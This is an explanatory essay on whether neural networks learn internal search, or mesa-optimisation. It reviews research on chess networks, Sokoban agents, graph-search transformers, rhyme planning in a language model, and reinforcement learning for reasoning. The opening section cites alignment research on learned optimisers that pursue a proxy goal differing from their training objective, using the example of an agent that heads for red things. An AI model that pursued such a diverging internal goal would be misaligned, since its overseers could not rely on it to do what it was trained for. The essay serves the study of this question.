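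*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of options for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. When another optimiser, such as gradient descent, produces such a system, the paper calls it a "mesa-optimiser". Its example is the human brain. Evolution selected for reproduction, but the brains it produced search for ways to reach their own goals, and some people decide not to have children. Similarly, an AI agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to head for red things instead of doors.

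### Reasons to expect internal search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search pays off when a system faces many different situations. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation power, and there are N situations that each need a different response. A system that searches adds x bits of its own in every situation, but training has to spend f(x) bits to produce that ability. It spreads the rest over the N situations, so each one gets

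(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x, training that puts everything into ready-made responses gives each situation 100 bits when there are 10 situations, but only 20 bits when there are 50. Training that puts everything into the ability to search gives each situation 50 bits however many there are, so search is better when there are more than 20. This toy model assumes that the situations have nothing in common. If a response learned in one also helps in others, ready-made responses remain competitive at larger numbers of situations.

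They also argue that if training favours short descriptions, it might produce a program that can solve any maze, even when there is only one maze to learn from. Such a program is short, while a list of turns through one long maze takes many bits to write down.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that search can begin by ignoring most of a problem's constraints, then use the solution to that easier problem to guide work on the full one. Someone planning a trip to the shops, for example, notices that time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they find a gap in the calendar first and choose a shop afterwards. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to where to look next. Wentworth is replying to people who doubt that trained AI systems search because they picture search as proposing whole plans and rejecting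 most of them.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. He expects training to favour such a process because it can use itself to solve parts of a larger problem. For example, a program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same method to plan the leg from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, doubted that training favours short descriptions. He wrote that engineers could compress models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell sharply, so most of the parameters seemed necessary. But he found the argument from general-purpose heuristics strong, and it made him think internal search was more likely.

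### Reasons to expect stored responses

Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network trained on it doesn't need to search. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favours doing most of the work during training. Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance, because there would be no series of small improvements leading to it.

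The number of steps a system can take also affects whether it searches. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can't simply keep searching until it finds an answer. Hubinger and colleagues expected systems that can store intermediate results to be more likely to search. Language models that write out their reasoning now routinely store such results, since each word they write becomes part of the input for the next.

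### Selection and control

The definition that Hubinger and colleagues use leaves out systems that steer towards a result without trying out options. Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that both kinds of system count as optimisation but need separate analysis. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, can build any candidate, get a score for it and try another, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, so it has to correct its course as it goes.

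Thermostats and plants are also controllers. A chess program combines selection and control, because it can't take back a move in a real game but can choose each move by comparing many simulated continuations. Demski calls this the best way known to build a powerful controller. He admits that he has no exact definition of the difference between selection and control, and that natural selection fits awkwardly, since every candidate organism has to live in the real world.

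Beating blind search doesn't show that a system compares alternatives. An amoeba that follows a chemical to food beats blind search, but it may be a controller that never compares two routes. A network that plays chess well may also choose its moves without comparing them.

### Grandmaster chess without a search program

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network could plausibly play chess well only if it learned something like a tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play by learning the results of another program's search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took the positions from 10 million games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained a transformer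 with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, few of which had starting positions from the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, possibly because programs take more advantage of its occasional blunders and don't resign when they are losing.

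The experiment is good evidence that a system can play chess very well without running a search program during play. Stockfish had already done the search, and training compressed the results into the network. However, the software around the network still runs through every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, which is a search one move deep. The experiment also does not rule out a deeper search inside the network.

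When several moves all win, the network may start on one winning line, then switch to another, and so fail to finish the game. This suggests that it doesn't keep to a plan. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among such moves.

Explicit search still helps a great deal. In the same study, the best version of another program, Leela Chess Zero, had a tournament rating of 2418 without search and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. Under the usual rating formula, the version with search would score about 93% of the points in a match between the two.

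### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela's network does some of this work internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off Leela's search program and studied the network that proposes its moves. This network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

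They tested where the network stores information by changing a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that a different move became best. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network while it processed the original. In most cases this made little difference, but one square mattered far more than expected: the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply to the first. Copying that square's activations in a late layer typically cut the probability the network gave to the correct move from 50% to 13%. Excluding squares involved in the current move or the changed piece, copying the most influential other square typically cut it from 50% to 37%.

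Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the current one. Removing it had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the later move from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time.

These results show look-ahead along one line of play, but a search has to compare several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) therefore examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was hard to read.

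The network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the solution but the network played a different move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers suppressed the later layers' bias toward safe positions, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

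At least one strong chess network, Leela, contains something like a short search, mixed with learned habits that can overrule it. The search may have developed because Leela's developers train the network to predict which moves a full tree search will examine most, and looking ahead is a good way to predict that.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning program, a model of the game's rules or the results of another program's search.

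The researchers trained classifiers to read the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a puzzle, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a short route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it.

The agent also acted on these plans. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to represent the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random edits of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. Making the agent wait five turns before its first move improved its plans.

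In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some of its activations represent pushes in a particular direction, and fixed patterns of connections extend a route one square at a time. A wall produces negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps so another route can take over. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

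The researchers used this knowledge to make the connections that extend routes 40% stronger. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after this change it solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board.

This is the clearest evidence that an outer search can produce an internal one. The network builds candidate routes, drops those that fail and acts on the rest. But its design makes this easier than usual, because its activations form a grid that matches the board and it repeats the same calculations several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simpler kind of network and in a version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether an agent of any design would learn to plan in any environment.

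### Searching a network of points

A graph is a set of points with links between them, and finding a path through one is a simple model of reasoning. For example, if mammals are warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals can shiver, then a path leads from "Alice is a mammal" through "Alice is warm-blooded" to "Alice can shiver". *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that had to name the next point on a path from a starting point to a goal.

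Transformers' success at searching graphs depended on their training data. In randomly generated graphs the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a transformer trained on these failed when the goal was farther away. One trained on a balanced mixture of distances was almost perfect. For all points in parallel, it computed which other points could be reached from each. If one layer has computed that point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer can combine these results to show that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer.

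In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points in a graph are connected, as long as connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. With six layers, the limit is 729 steps. This result weakens the argument that a single pass has too few steps for search. They also explain that the network learns the exact method when trained on graphs within this limit, but learns a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has when trained on graphs that exceed it.

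In the 2024 study, larger graphs were harder for transformers to learn, and neither extra parameters nor writing out the steps solved the problem. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, have since proved that two layers are enough for depth-first search if the network writes down each move, including its returns from dead ends. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network can also look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move, which is 129 steps for ten layers.

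They also prove that gradient descent can teach the two-layer version to search graphs that were not in its training data. The proof requires carefully designed training examples, so it doesn't show that a language model would learn the same method from ordinary text. It does show that the earlier failures were not due to an inherent limit of transformers.

### Planned rhymes

There is also some evidence that language models plan ahead. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present before the model wrote the first word of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activations for "green",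 it wrote one that ended in "green".

A model that produces one word at a time can therefore build toward a word several steps away, but it is less clear whether this is search. The experiment found two candidate words but didn't show that the model compared the lines they would lead to. The model may simply have selected the word that the first line made most likely.

### Search in written reasoning

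Search is much easier to see when a model writes out its reasoning or when software makes it try several answers. There are several ways to do this:

- In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins.
- In best-of-N, a checker or another model scores N answers and keeps the best.
- In backtracking, the model gives up on a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point.
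- In tree search, the model proposes several next steps, and software follows the most promising ones. Beam search is a version that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 35% of the time, more votes make that wrong answer more certain to win. Yet ten attempts would include a right answer 97% of the time, so a reliable checker, like the scoring programs in AlphaEvolve, would nearly always find one.

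*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 language model, on 100 puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One written answer | 17% | 1 |
| Majority voting | 23% | 10 |
| Best-of-N | 27% | 20 |
| Beam search | 35% | 124 |
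| Depth-first search without a language model | 100% | 1,623 |

The model saved most of the steps but often discarded the right path. Lin and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a program that first prompts a model for a direct answer. If that fails, the program breaks the puzzle into smaller ones, drops those the model rates as hopeless and tries the rest, most promising first. It solved nearly every puzzle, with up to 99.1% fewer steps than brute force.

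These percentages are now out of date, since newer models explore unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, more efficiently than most people do. The division of labour between model and search is still useful for understanding these newer systems. The model supplies the heuristics that Newell and Simon thought made grandmasters' small searches possible, and the search makes up for the heuristics' mistakes.

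### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether this gives a model any solutions it didn't already have. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose, the base models (the same models before this training) caught up and often overtook them.

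Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. It solves 8% of the set on average with one attempt per problem and nearly 80% with 64. After training, it has a 60% chance per attempt on 50 of those 80 problems and no chance on the rest. The trained model solves 30% with one attempt, but never more than 50% however many attempts it gets. With ten or more attempts, the base model solves more. In this example, training has made some solutions more likely at the expense of others without adding new ones.

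*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this account. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. When given 64 attempts, the base model solved each problem at least once. According to the study, most of the gain from short training came from better formatting and structure, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

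Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the gain more precisely by running a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each point they compared the two models' most probable next word or part of a word. These differed at only about 4% of points.

| Version | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
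| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A few borrowed choices recovered about 90% of the gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't have the same effect. The gain depended on which step the model chose when several were possible, much as Newell and Simon defined intelligence by wise choices about what to do next.

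The mixture of the two models also kept more variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. But success rates with so many attempts include some luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

Other training methods do seem to extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the problems at the edge of a model's ability and gives the model a teacher's guidance on them before applying reinforcement learning. In three families of models, the success rate rose both with one attempt per problem and with 256.

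*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning can produce new solutions. It reports an argument that it can't, because reinforcement learning only chooses among words that the base model could already have produced. But a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this includes solutions that it would never find in practice. If a proof needs 20 correct decisions and the model makes each correctly 10% of the time, it will find the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time.

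That raises search efficiency, K, by about 19 points. Calling such a proof "already there" is like saying that Borges's library already contains every future invention. Reinforcement learning stalls when success is this rare, which is why easier problems and a teacher's guidance can matter so much.

### How to recognise a search inside a network

Finding a future move in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network searches. A classifier can detect information that the network never uses, and a network might represent the one move it is about to make without considering any other.

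Better evidence of search would be that a network represents options it then rejects, and that changing its estimate of where an option leads changes its choice. The network should also be able to handle a new goal, as Wentworth's definition requires. A thermostat fails because it doesn't represent options it rejects, and a list of memorised routes fails because it can't handle a new goal.

| System | Represents options it rejects | Chooses by where they lead | Copes with new goals |
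|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Probably | Some evidence | Not shown |
| Sokoban agents | Yes | Yes, it drops blocked routes | Yes, including extra targets |
| Small graph transformers | Yes | Yes, by whether they reach the goal | Yes, within a size limit |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhymes | Yes | Not shown | Partly, with an inserted word |

Read strictly, Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicit objective inside the network. Such an objective is hard to identify even in the Sokoban agents, where a preference for routes that join boxes to targets is spread over many connections.

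These tests are harder to apply to the large language models that now prove theorems. Researchers knew where to look in the chess and Sokoban networks because those networks store information about each square in activations that belong to that square. A proof has no such grid, so researchers would first have to work out how a model's activations represent a rejected line of argument.
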